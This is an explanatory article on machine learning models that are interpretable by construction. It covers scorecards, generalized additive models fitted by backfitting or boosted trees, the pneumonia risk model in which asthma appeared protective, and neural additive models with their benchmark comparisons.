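# Interpretable by Construction: Additive Models, Decision Trees and Global Average Pooling

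## What it means for an architecture to be interpretable by construction

A machine learning model is interpretable by construction when it computes each prediction from parts that a person can inspect, so that nobody needs a second model to explain it. Additive models, which sum one curve per feature (an input variable such as age), are the standard example; decision trees and certain image networks are others. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, list the competing names for the idea: ante-hoc, inherently interpretable, explainable-by-design, self-interpretable. An opaque model, such as an unrestricted deep network or a large ensemble of trees, has no parts whose meaning a person can read directly. To explain its outputs, people have to apply a separate method after training, and the result is called a post-hoc explanation.

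*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a five-term scoring system for the risk that someone released from prison will be arrested again within three years. It adds one point for two or more prior arrests, another for a longer record, one for an arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being 18 to 24 at release. It subtracts a point for being 40 or older. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, which corresponds to a risk of 73.1%. A learning algorithm called RiskSLIM chose the features and points from data, but the resulting system is simple enough that showing the sum explains the prediction.

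Suppose a neural network gives the same person the same 73.1%. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to it. To train the network by gradient descent, a program repeatedly measures the error on example cases, computes the derivative of that error with respect to every weight, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) attributes the opacity of such networks to their dense connections, which combine many features into joint effects that are hard to separate. An analyst cannot point to the weight for youth, so they use a separate method to explain the prediction. A popular one, described in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton,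 2016), fits a small linear model to the network's behaviour near this one case and reports its coefficients. These might well come out as "youth and prior arrests raised the risk", just like the card. But they are the linear model's coefficients, and the network did not use them to compute the 73.1%.

The card also shows how a sum becomes a probability. If an event has probability $p$, its odds are $p/(1-p)$ and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The risks that Rudin prints fit a simple rule, log-odds = score − 1:

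| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A score of 2 means log-odds of 1, so the odds are $e^1 \approx 2.72$ to 1 and the probability is 2.72/3.72, or 73.1%. The link function relates the sum to the predicted quantity. For yes-or-no outcomes it is usually the log-odds; for a quantity such as a house price, the sum can be used as the prediction directly. Each extra point always multiplies the odds by 2.72, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting score. Going from a score of 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, while going from 3 to 4 adds only 7. It is therefore a mistake to read a curve plotted in log-odds as if it showed changes in probability.

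### Faithful explanations and the high-stakes case

An explanation is faithful when it matches what the model computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that faithfulness should be kept separate from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a text classifier with a heat map that marks random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when the classifier is wrong. Users would do better with this map because marked punctuation would alert them to a wrong answer. The map would still bear no relation to how the classifier works, so an explanation can help people without being faithful.

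Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, built her case against post-hoc explanation on this gap, and she aimed it at decisions about bail, parole and medical treatment. If an explanation reproduced the original model completely, she argues, one could throw the original away and keep the explanation. Short of that it must be wrong somewhere, and an explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%. Agreement on the output can also hide a different computation. Age and criminal history correlate with race in recidivism data, so a rule that mentions race can imitate a model that never uses it. Rudin thinks that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in 2016 with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score in wide use in American courts. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on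 race. (COMPAS is not a neural network, and by Rudin's reading of its documentation it would be quite readable if its owner published it. Secrecy makes it opaque, but the inference from the stand-in to the original fails in the same way.)

Some of Rudin's reasons for preferring interpretable models are more mundane. COMPAS needs over 130 entries per person, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all surveys contain an error. A judge who can see which factors go into a score can also see what is missing. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects many judges do not know this. She suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well.

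Her argument about fidelity is too strong, because an account of one prediction can be exact without reproducing the whole model. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) grant that post-hoc methods which intervene on a network's internal components are more faithful locally, though the many small findings are hard to combine into an account of the whole network. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) contains a more careful version of the argument, which is that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle, but nothing guarantees that they will, because standard training optimises only for prediction. That version seems right, and it is enough to justify interest in models that can be interpreted without relying on post-hoc methods.

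A model described as interpretable may not be. Gao and colleagues count a design as intrinsically interpretable if its readable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing one of them changes the output. The scorecard passes, since changing the points for youth changes the risk. The linear stand-in fails, since changing its coefficients has no effect on the network's output. But this is a somewhat weak test of faithfulness. Attention weights, the numbers with which many language networks mix information from different words, lie on the path, yet Jacovi and Goldberg cite several studies that cast doubt on them as explanations. A network does much else with a word besides weighting it. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat inherent interpretability as a claim that has to be verified by the same standards as any post-hoc method. They also want faithfulness judged by degree, for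 particular tasks and kinds of input, because they expect that nearly everything would fail a strict pass-or-fail standard. A five-term scorecard is quick to check because it consists only of those terms, while a network with a readable final layer on top of many unread ones takes longer.

### Simulating a model and reading its parts

Lipton pointed out that people mean different things when they call a model transparent. One is simulatability: a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation to the prediction. Another is decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation of its own. (He adds a third, algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure, for instance whether one can prove that it settles on a unique solution.)

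A model can be too large to understand as a whole even when a person can read its parts. Nobody can hold an additive model with 200 curves in mind at once, but one can read any of the curves. A decision tree falls somewhere between because, as Lipton notes, its total size may grow much faster than the path to a single prediction. A full tree ten levels deep has 1,024 leaves, but each prediction takes only ten tests, so one can follow the reasoning for one patient without understanding the whole tree.

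Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, because a large enough one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Nine years later, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*. They argue that the field still has no consistent definition or test of inherent explainability and relies on "we know it when we see it". Their own test is to represent a model as a graph, break it into pieces, explain each piece and then combine the explanations. A large regression may fail this test, while a sparse neural network may pass. The architecture therefore provides readable parts, but whether anyone can understand the whole model depends on its size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, caps the depth of its standard decision trees for this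 reason.

Reading a model one part at a time can also mislead, even when each part is legible, because what a part means depends on which other parts are in the model. Lipton's example is a linear model of flu risk with a weight for vaccination. The weight can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or weak immunity, presumably because the people most at risk are also the ones who get the vaccine.

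### The inputs have to mean something

Decomposability also requires inputs that people can understand. If the inputs are anonymous codes or heavily engineered combinations of other variables, the parts of the model are hard to interpret too. A smooth curve over "component 7" explains nothing to a reader who doesn't know what component 7 measures. Linear models are therefore not always easier to interpret than neural networks, though they are commonly described that way. Lipton observes that linear models often need heavy feature engineering to match the performance of networks, which run on raw or lightly processed inputs. He cites clinical time series where a linear model could approach a recurrent network's performance only by giving up decomposability.

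Meaningful inputs are easiest to find in tabular data, where each row is an observation and each column is a variable such as age or number of past strokes. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contrasts tabular data with raw data, in which a single pixel or bit of a sound file is not useful on its own. A curve showing how one pixel's brightness affects a prediction would be exact and faithful to the model, but it would not help anyone understand the prediction. Image models therefore need a different kind of interpretable part, usually location in the image.

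That candidate comes from the convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image and applies the same kernel at every position. Each kernel's responses form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values where the kernel's pattern appears. Later layers do the same to the previous layer's maps, and pooling layers in between shrink the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small window. The university lecture *Inherently interpretable models* (Chen, Covert and Lee, 2022) uses the network VGG as its example. VGG's final set of 512 feature maps holds 25,088 values in all, so each map is a coarse grid of 49 cells.

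A value's receptive field is the region of the input image that can affect it. This region is 3 pixels wide after one layer with 3-by-3 kernels and 5 after two, and pooling makes it grow faster. A value in the top left of a late feature map thus responds mainly to the top left of the picture. Class activation maps rely on this correspondence when they add up the final feature maps to show where the evidence for a class lies. Chen and colleagues warn that the correspondence may not hold in the later layers of very deep networks. Even where it holds, we learn fairly little about what a value means from its location. Rudin shows two post-hoc heat maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look essentially the same.

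### Two ways of giving up expressiveness

People who call a readable model "less expressive" may mean that its architecture cannot represent some functions at any size, or that it makes more errors on real data than an opaque model would. A sum of single-feature curves is less expressive in the first sense, because it cannot make the effect of age depend on blood pressure, however flexible the curves are. A model with this kind of limit can still be as accurate as an opaque one if predicting the data well doesn't require the functions it excludes.

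Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, made the relation precise for classification. Let $H$ be all the models under consideration and $H_I$ the subset that somebody judges interpretable. The error rate of a trained model splits into two pieces. The approximation error $R^*$ is the lowest error rate that any model in the class could reach on the population. The estimation error is how far the trained model falls short of that best one, having had only a finite sample to learn from. Because $H_I$ sits inside $H$, its best model cannot beat the best in $H$:

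$$R^*(H_I) \ge R^*(H)$$

Restricting the model class to interpretable models often reduces estimation error, because a smaller class leaves less room to fit noise. In a hypothetical case, the best opaque model errs on 10% of cases and the best interpretable one on 12%. With a few hundred training examples, overfitting might add 6 percentage points to the first and 2 to the second, so the interpretable model has the lower error, at 14% against 16%. With millions of examples, both additions shrink towards zero and the opaque model has the lower error, at about 10% against 12%. The restriction can therefore lower accuracy, raise it or leave it unchanged. Dziugaite and colleagues assume a learner that finds the model with the fewest training errors and a yes-or-no judgement of interpretability made without looking at the training data, so their result classifies the possible effects on accuracy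 without measuring their size. Researchers still dispute whether accuracy has to suffer in practice, and Rudin calls the trade-off a myth.

Requiring a learner to return a short rule can make learning computationally harder. Finding an accurate rule of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions joined by "and", is intractable under standard assumptions, even when such a rule exists. The problem becomes tractable if the learner may return a much longer formula that computes the same function.

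Two metrics are very common for measuring the loss on real data. For yes-or-no outcomes, it is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly drawn positive case gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so a model whose probabilities are all far too high can still have an excellent AUC. The AUC also depends on which cases are in the sample. Rudin and colleagues report an example from fertility medicine in which a published AUC was too high because the sample contained many obvious cases. For example, if half of all pairs are easy and a model ranks all of those correctly, but ranks only 70% of the hard pairs correctly, its AUC is 0.85. For numerical outcomes, the metric is the RMSE, or root mean squared error, which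 is the square root of the average squared error. It has the same units as the quantity being predicted and gives large errors extra weight. Errors of 1, 1 and 4 degrees have an average of 2 but an RMSE of about 2.4.

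## Additive models fitted with boosted trees: the pneumonia risk model

A generalized additive model (GAM) works like the recidivism scorecard, except that each feature contributes the height of a curve instead of a fixed number of points. The model adds these heights to a constant:

$$g(E[y]) = b + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_K(x_K)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the expected outcome for a case with these feature values. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the probability of a yes. The function $g$ is the link function, $b$ is a constant, and each $f_j$ is the shape function of one feature. If every shape function is a straight line, the model is linear.

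Hastie and Tibshirani (1986) proposed this class in *Generalized Additive Models* because straight lines were too rigid. Averaging the outcomes of similar past cases avoids assuming any formula, but with many features, almost no past case is similar in all of them. An additive model only needs cases that are close in one feature at a time. One of their examples used data from 306 patients after breast cancer surgery. Compared with a model that gave every patient the same chance of surviving five years, curves for age, year of operation and number of affected lymph nodes reduced the misfit by 13%, while straight lines reduced it by 7%.

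### Backfitting

If an analyst already knew every curve but one, finding the last would be easy. They would subtract the constant and the known curves from each outcome, plot what remained against the last feature, and draw a smooth curve through the points. Backfitting, which Hastie and Tibshirani credit to Friedman and Stuetzle (1981), starts without knowing any of the curves and applies this step anyway:

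1. Set $b$ to the average outcome and every curve to zero.
2. Take the first feature. From each outcome, subtract $b$ and the current values of all the other curves.
3. Fit a smooth curve to what remains, as a function of this feature alone, and put it in place of the feature's old curve.
4. Centre the new curve by shifting it up or down until its average over the data is zero.
5. Do the same for the next feature. After the last one, start again with the first, and stop when the squared error no longer falls.

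If the curves were not centred, one could raise the age curve by 5 and lower the blood pressure curve by 5 without changing any prediction, so the height of a curve would be arbitrary. After centring, a value above zero means that the feature raises the prediction for that case relative to the average.

The repetition matters when features are correlated. In an invented example, six flats each rent for a base amount, plus 60 if they have a balcony and 30 if they have a lift. Two flats have both, two have neither, one has only the balcony and one has only the lift. Flats with a balcony cost 70 more on average than flats without, rather than 60, because they are also more likely to have a lift. The first pass estimates 70 for the balcony and then about 27 for the lift. The second pass subtracts the lift's 27 before re-estimating the balcony, and arrives at 61 for the balcony and just under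 30 for the lift. After the third pass, both estimates are within 0.2 of the true values.

Backfitting doesn't work directly on yes-or-no outcomes, because log-odds can't be subtracted from a 0 or a 1. Hastie and Tibshirani use the current predictions to convert each outcome into an approximate value on the log-odds scale, run backfitting on those values, and repeat the conversion with the improved predictions.

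### Small trees in place of smooth curves

Backfitting works with many kinds of curve. A common choice is the spline, a chain of polynomial pieces that join smoothly, with a penalty on bending. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, compared splines with decision trees on 12 datasets and found that splines tend to underfit. Some real relationships have sudden steps. Water freezes at a particular temperature, and lenders and clinicians often use thresholds to make decisions. A tree that tests only one feature can represent a step directly. For example, a tree with three leaves splits age into three ranges and assigns a constant to each.

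One such tree is crude, so Lou and colleagues add up many of them by gradient boosting. The algorithm fits a small tree to the current errors using only the first feature, and adds that tree to the first feature's curve. It then recomputes the errors and does the same for the second feature, cycling through all the features for many rounds. Backfitting replaces a feature's old curve each time it refits that feature, whereas boosting keeps the old curve and adds a correction. In their experiments, this made boosting faster, and boosting was also more reliable for yes-or-no outcomes, where some backfitting runs never converged. At each step they also used bagging, which means fitting 100 trees to random resamples of the data and averaging them, so that the result doesn't depend too much on a few unusual cases.

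The trees have to stay small. Versions with two to four leaves did best, and versions with 16 fitted noise. If the error of a standard spline GAM counts as 1.00, the best tree-based method averaged 0.95, linear models 1.45, and random forests 0.84. (A random forest averages many large trees that can combine features freely, so it is an opaque model.)

Results on individual tasks varied widely around those averages. On three of the five real regression tasks, plain linear regression came within about 4% of the splines, so fitting curves helped very little. But for predicting the strength of concrete, the RMSE fell from 10.43 with linear regression to 5.67 with splines and 4.89 with trees, about level with the random forest's 4.98. The additive models fell furthest behind the random forest on a task of telling the letters A–M from N–Z, where the best additive model got 17.2% wrong and the random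 forest 6.2%. Lou and colleagues attributed such gaps to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

A GAM built from thousands of trees might sound as opaque as a random forest. But all the trees for one feature test only that feature, and a sum of step functions of age is itself a step function of age. Here are three invented trees for age, with values in log-odds:

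| | Under 50 | 50 to 69 | 70 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1, split at 50 | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Tree 2, split at 70 | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| Tree 3, split at 50 | −0.05 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Sum | −0.20 | +0.02 | +0.17 |

After training, one can discard the trees and keep the bottom row without losing anything. The plotted curve is therefore exactly what the model computes.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used implementation of this method. According to InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, the documentation of the software library that contains it, the EBM adds only a small fraction of each tree's correction (a very low learning rate) so that the order of the features does not matter. In the example of the flats, the balcony would then no longer get all the shared credit just because it came first. An EBM predicts by looking up one value per feature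 and adding them, which makes it very fast to run, although training takes somewhat longer than for similar methods.

### Scoring one patient

Suppose a model predicts the risk of dying from pneumonia using only four features, and the patient is an 82-year-old with asthma who is breathing 40 times a minute and has a normal temperature. The contribution for age comes from the real model below, and the other three are invented. The constant corresponds to a risk of about 10%.

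| Term | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Constant | −2.20 |
| Age 82 | +0.20 |
| Asthma: yes | −0.30 |
| Breathing rate 40 | +0.50 |
| Temperature 37 °C | −0.10 |
| Total | −1.90 |

The probability is $1/(1+e^{1.90})$, or 13.0%. Anyone can see that fast breathing raised this patient's predicted risk most and that asthma lowered it, which should seem strange.

### Why a hospital project rejected its most accurate model

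In a mid-1990s project, researchers at several American institutions set out to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk ones at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the most accurate of the methods the researchers compared. On one dataset the networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, the linear model with a log-odds link. On another dataset they led by about 0.02. The researchers nevertheless decided that the networks were too risky for real patients and used logistic regression.

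The reason was an if-then rule, learned by a program from one of the project's datasets, that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the neural networks and later joined Microsoft Research, describes the doctors' reaction in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017). They regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, but after some thought concluded that the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatics with pneumonia at once, often straight to intensive care. Asthmatics also watch their breathing and probably seek help sooner. They got such quick and aggressive treatment that they died less often than other patients.

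The rule was therefore correct about patients who had received this care. But the researchers wanted to use the predictions to decide who should get the care. An asthmatic with a low score might be sent home and so lose the treatment that had made the score low. Accuracy tests could not reveal the problem, because hospitals had given the asthmatics in the test data the same care.

Nobody had confirmed that the neural networks contained the same pattern, but Caruana and colleagues consider it certain. It would be surprising if the most accurate models had failed to learn an effect that a weaker one learned from the same data. The researchers knew of ways to repair a network, such as retraining it without the asthmatics. They decided against using the networks because they could not tell which other patterns of this kind the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might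 also receive more aggressive care, and a network could have learned from this that pregnancy is protective. The logistic regression had the asthma problem too, but only in a single negative weight, which the researchers could set to zero or make positive.

### What the 2015 model showed

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the pneumonia datasets with a GA2M, which adds shape functions for a few chosen pairs of features to a GAM. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, had introduced this type of model, whose algorithm fits the single-feature curves first and then looks for pairs that explain what is left. The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. The researchers trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. With 46 features and 10 pairs, the model had 56 terms. The same paper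 reports a second study, on predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. The AUCs on the test patients were:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (unrestricted boosting) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

Both additive models beat both opaque ones on pneumonia, but the leads are small and the paper gives no margins of error for them. If the test patients died at the overall rate, only about 470 of them died, so a gap of a few thousandths could easily be chance. The table also lacks a neural network, although a lead of 0.02 over logistic regression would put the old networks roughly level with the GA2M. The results support the claim that the readable models gave up little or no accuracy on this task, but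 they don't establish that the GA2M was the better predictor.

The GA2M beat logistic regression partly because its curves were finer. For the logistic model, medical experts had cut each continuous feature into ranges, such as ages 55–63 and 64–68. When Caruana and colleagues gave the GA2M those ranges instead of the raw numbers, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which was most of its lead.

The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, effects nobody had noticed in the 1990s. In his 2017 account, Caruana also lists heart disease. He presumes the explanation is similar, since people with these conditions already see doctors regularly and probably get to hospital faster and receive more aggressive care. The rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the researchers could see only part of the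 problem even though its rules were readable.

Some curves reflected how the hospitals had recorded the data more than they reflected medicine. The heart rate curve showed high risk at both extremes and was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The dataset contained no heart rates in that range. For 91% of patients the entry was 0, apparently because staff had not measured the rate or had assumed it was normal.

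The age curve is flat at −0.27 up to about 50, crosses zero near 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86, with small jumps at 67 and 86 and a drop after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might reflect retirement, with its changes in activity and health insurance, and that the second might arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. They suspect that the drop after 100 is noise, because the data include very few people that old. A spline fitted to the same data shows only the general rise. Trees can pick up real steps that splines smooth away, but they also produce steps that aren't real, and it isn't possible to tell which are real from the plot alone.

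The shapes of the curves also do not show which patterns are dangerous. Asthma lowers the predicted risk and cancer raises it, but a reader who did not know that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia would have missed the problem. People who did know could spot it on the plots, but they had to find out how hospitals treated asthmatics to understand what was wrong. Caruana and colleagues had only a suspicion about chest pain and chronic lung disease, and they wanted further investigation before changing anything.

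It is fair to ask whether a post-hoc method would have done as well. Once somebody suspects asthma, they can switch that feature on and off in a neural network's input and watch the prediction change. With 46 features, they could even try each in turn. But in an unrestricted network the effect of the switch may differ from patient to patient, so a handful of trials could miss the problem. In a GAM, the effect on the log-odds is the same for everyone, and one plot shows all of it. (In a GA2M, one has to check the pair terms as well.)

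### Editing a curve

Because each term is separate, an expert can change one without changing the others. Caruana and colleagues describe repairing the asthma term either by setting it to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the score. For the invented patient above, setting the term to zero changes the total from −1.90 to −1.60 and the risk from 13.0% to 16.8%. Redrawing the term from −0.30 to +0.30 gives a risk of 21.4%.

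Because each curve is centred to average zero over the training data, deleting one does not change the average log-odds score. The paper concludes that deletion introduces no bias into the predictions. This is slightly too strong, because the average probability can still shift a little when the average log-odds does not. A redrawn curve needs to be centred again, or it will shift every patient's predicted risk.

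Caruana advises against leaving asthma out of the training data, both in the 2017 account and in his slides for *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017). He recommends training the model with such features and editing their curves afterwards, because features correlated with asthma can otherwise absorb its effect. For the same reason, even deleting the finished curve may not remove the effect completely.

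A more basic difficulty with editing is that the expert cannot work out the new curve from the data. Measuring how dangerous pneumonia is for asthmatics without prompt care would require withholding that care, and Caruana notes in his slides that collecting such data would be unethical. The +0.30 above would have to come from medical judgement. The old test set cannot confirm the edit either. Asthmatics in those records died less often, so a repaired model will probably score a slightly lower AUC on them even if it is much safer to use.

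Whether the asthma term needs repair depends on the model's purpose. Caruana points out that an insurer who wants to forecast deaths under existing care should keep the term as it is, because it makes the forecast more accurate. The same term is dangerous in a model used to decide whom to admit.

### Readmission, with thousands of terms

An expert can look through 56 plots in an afternoon. The readmission model was much larger, with 4,456 terms and 3,956 features, including lab results and summaries of doctors' notes. Caruana and colleagues trained it on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested it on 100,823 from 2013. The task was to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days, as roughly 9% of the test patients were. Its AUC of 0.7833 was practically equal to LogitBoost's 0.7835.

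The model has too many terms (4,456) to check one by one, so the paper explains predictions for individual patients by sorting the terms by how much each adds to that patient's risk. One patient had a predicted readmission risk of 93%. The top four terms all counted earlier hospital stays, 40 in total and 19 in the past year. For another patient, also at 93%, the top six terms were for drugs, mostly for chemotherapy or suppressing the immune system, which suggested a cancer that was not responding to treatment.

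These short lists are accurate but incomplete. The six drug terms add up to 1.54, which multiplies the odds of readmission by about 4.7 (the paper gives three, which is too low). Raising the risk from the average of 9% to 93% requires an increase of nearly 4.9 in the log-odds, so the six terms shown account for about a third of the increase. The rest comes from terms that the reader doesn't see. A pattern like the asthma one could be among them, and an expert who reviewed only the top of each patient's list might never find it.

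## Neural additive models: one small network per feature

An EBM is hard to build into a larger model that learns by gradient descent. A small shift in a tree's threshold usually changes no prediction, so there is no gradient to follow. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) proposed a GAM without this limitation. Each shape function in a neural additive model (NAM) is a small neural network that takes one feature and returns one number. The model adds up these numbers, like any other GAM. Rich Caruana, from the pneumonia study, co-wrote the paper.

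The usual feature network has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, which comes to 6,401 parameters. Training updates all the feature networks at the same time, whereas backfitting and boosting correct one curve at a time. For a yes-or-no outcome $y$ (1 or 0) and a predicted probability $p$, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The derivative of this error with respect to the total log-odds is $p - y$. Because the total is a sum, every feature network receives the same $p - y$. Suppose the invented pneumonia patient with a predicted risk of 13% died. Then $p - y$ is −0.87, and the next training step raises the age network's output around 82, the breathing-rate network's output around 40, and so on.

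Agarwal and colleagues use several methods to avoid fitting noise, including a penalty on the size of each network's output, which keeps a curve near zero unless the data support something else. They also switch off whole feature networks at random during training, so that effects are spread across correlated features. After training, they centre each curve on the training data, as in backfitting, and set the constant so that the average prediction matches the observed rate. They also train many copies of the model and plot all their curves together to show where they differ.

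### Readable curves from opaque networks

Nobody can read the 6,401 parameters of an age network, but age is its only input, so one can run it for every age from 18 to 100 and plot the 83 outputs. A continuous feature needs a fine grid of values. Once the outputs are plotted, one could discard the network, as one can discard the trees of an EBM. Tabulating the outputs this way is infeasible for an unrestricted network, because 17 features with only ten values each already give $10^{17}$ combinations.

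The curves therefore describe the computation exactly, but they do not explain why the model learned it. Agarwal and colleagues trained a NAM on MIMIC-II, a database of intensive care patients, to predict which patients would die. Its curve for PFratio, a measure of how well oxygen passes from the air into the blood, dips suddenly at 332. Most patients had no measurement, so the missing values were filled in with the average, 332. Doctors had often skipped the test because the patient seemed fine. The model also predicts a lower risk for patients with AIDS than for others. Doctors thought this was probably correct, because AIDS is among the more treatable reasons for being in intensive care. As Agarwal and colleagues warn, neither curve shows what would happen if a doctor intervened.

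The basic architecture is older than deep learning. William Potts proposed generalized additive neural networks in 1999, and de Waal and du Toit (2007) also worked on them. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Potts's method started with one hidden unit per feature. A person then looked at plots of what the model had failed to explain, decided whether to add or remove units, and trained the model again. This took so much work that the networks stayed tiny.

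### Sharp jumps and the ExU unit

Trees had beaten splines partly because they could represent sudden steps, and Agarwal and colleagues wanted NAMs to represent them too. They tested ordinary networks on a toy dataset of 100 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1. Each point has a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9 and 100 yes-or-no labels drawn with that probability, so the correct curve jumps at random from one point to the next.

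A network with 1,024 ReLU units (a ReLU returns its input if positive and zero otherwise) is large enough to represent this curve. After 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned only a fairly smooth line. A three-layer network also learned a smooth line. The problem disappeared when each training step used the whole dataset instead of a small batch, so the difficulty is in the training.

A sharp jump needs a steep slope, which means a very large weight, and gradient descent changes weights in small steps. The proposed remedy is the exp-centred unit, or ExU:

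$$h(x) = f(e^{w}(x - b))$$

Here $b$ sets the position of the jump, $e^w$ is the slope, and $f$ is a simple non-linear function. Raising $w$ from 4 to 5 raises the slope from 55 to 148, whereas an ordinary unit would have to change its weight by 93 for the same effect. Agarwal and colleagues use a ReLU capped at 1 for $f$, so the unit's output rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of $e^{-w}$. With $w = 4$ this distance is 0.018, slightly less than the gap of 0.020 between neighbouring points in the toy dataset, so a single unit can rise from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring points. Networks of ExU units fitted the toy data much better.

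However, the jumps in the toy data are random, so a model that reproduces them is overfitting. On real data, ExU networks need strong regularization. The best setting for a credit card fraud model ignored a random 80% of the hidden units at each training step. The tuned models used ExU units on two of five datasets and ReLU units on the other three. On the fraud data, the AUC was about 0.974 with ReLU units and 0.980 with ExU units. On MIMIC-II, both types scored about 0.829.

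Later results favour ordinary ReLU units over ExU units. Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles*, trained NAMs on MIMIC-III, a newer version of the intensive care database. The ExU version reached an AUC of 0.776, compared with 0.789 for a three-layer ReLU version and 0.790 for a single layer of 64 ReLU units. This is only one dataset, and the fraud data favour ExU units, but ReLU units seem the better default. Their curves are also easier to read, since the ExU curves tended to jump where the true relationship was smooth.

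### The original comparison on four datasets

Agarwal and colleagues compared NAMs with other models on MIMIC-II, the fraud data, house prices in California districts, and FICO credit scores. The other models included XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees that can combine features freely, and a deep network with ten hidden layers.

| Model | MIMIC-II (AUC) | Fraud (AUC) | Housing (RMSE) | FICO (RMSE) |
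|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Single decision tree | 0.768 | 0.956 | 0.720 | 4.900 |
| NAM | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| EBM | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Deep network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

(The paper describes its AUC as the area under a different curve, the precision-recall curve. But Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, found similar values on the same two datasets with the ordinary AUC, so this is probably a slip.)

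On MIMIC-II, the results of the NAM, the EBM and the deep network are within 0.005 of each other, less than the 0.007 to 0.009 by which each result varies between test folds. The deep network can model any combination of features, but this apparently did not improve its result. On the housing data, the deep network's error is 0.070 (12%) lower than the NAM's, a difference many times the variation between folds.

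Location probably explains much of this. The NAM's curve for longitude jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles, but house prices depend on longitude and latitude together. Bishop, a small town east of the Sierra Nevada, has almost the same longitude as Los Angeles and almost the same latitude as San Jose. A NAM therefore has to give Bishop almost the same longitude term as Los Angeles and almost the same latitude term as San Jose, although it is near neither city. When Radenovic and colleagues added functions of pairs of features to a NAM, its error on these data fell from 0.572 to 0.492, slightly below the 0.501 of their unrestricted network. The loss of accuracy therefore came from the additive form, not the small networks.

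The fraud result is less useful than it looks. Logistic regression already reached 0.975, which left little to gain. The dataset's owners had also replaced every feature except time and amount with anonymous combinations of the originals to protect confidentiality, so outsiders cannot interpret a NAM's curves for those combinations.

### What gradient training adds

NAMs were only about as accurate as EBMs, so the main argument for them was that gradient descent makes other things possible, such as multitask learning, in which a single model learns several related predictions. A multitask NAM has several small networks for each feature and computes a separate weighted sum of their outputs for each task. The tasks can share what they have in common, and each task still has one curve per feature.

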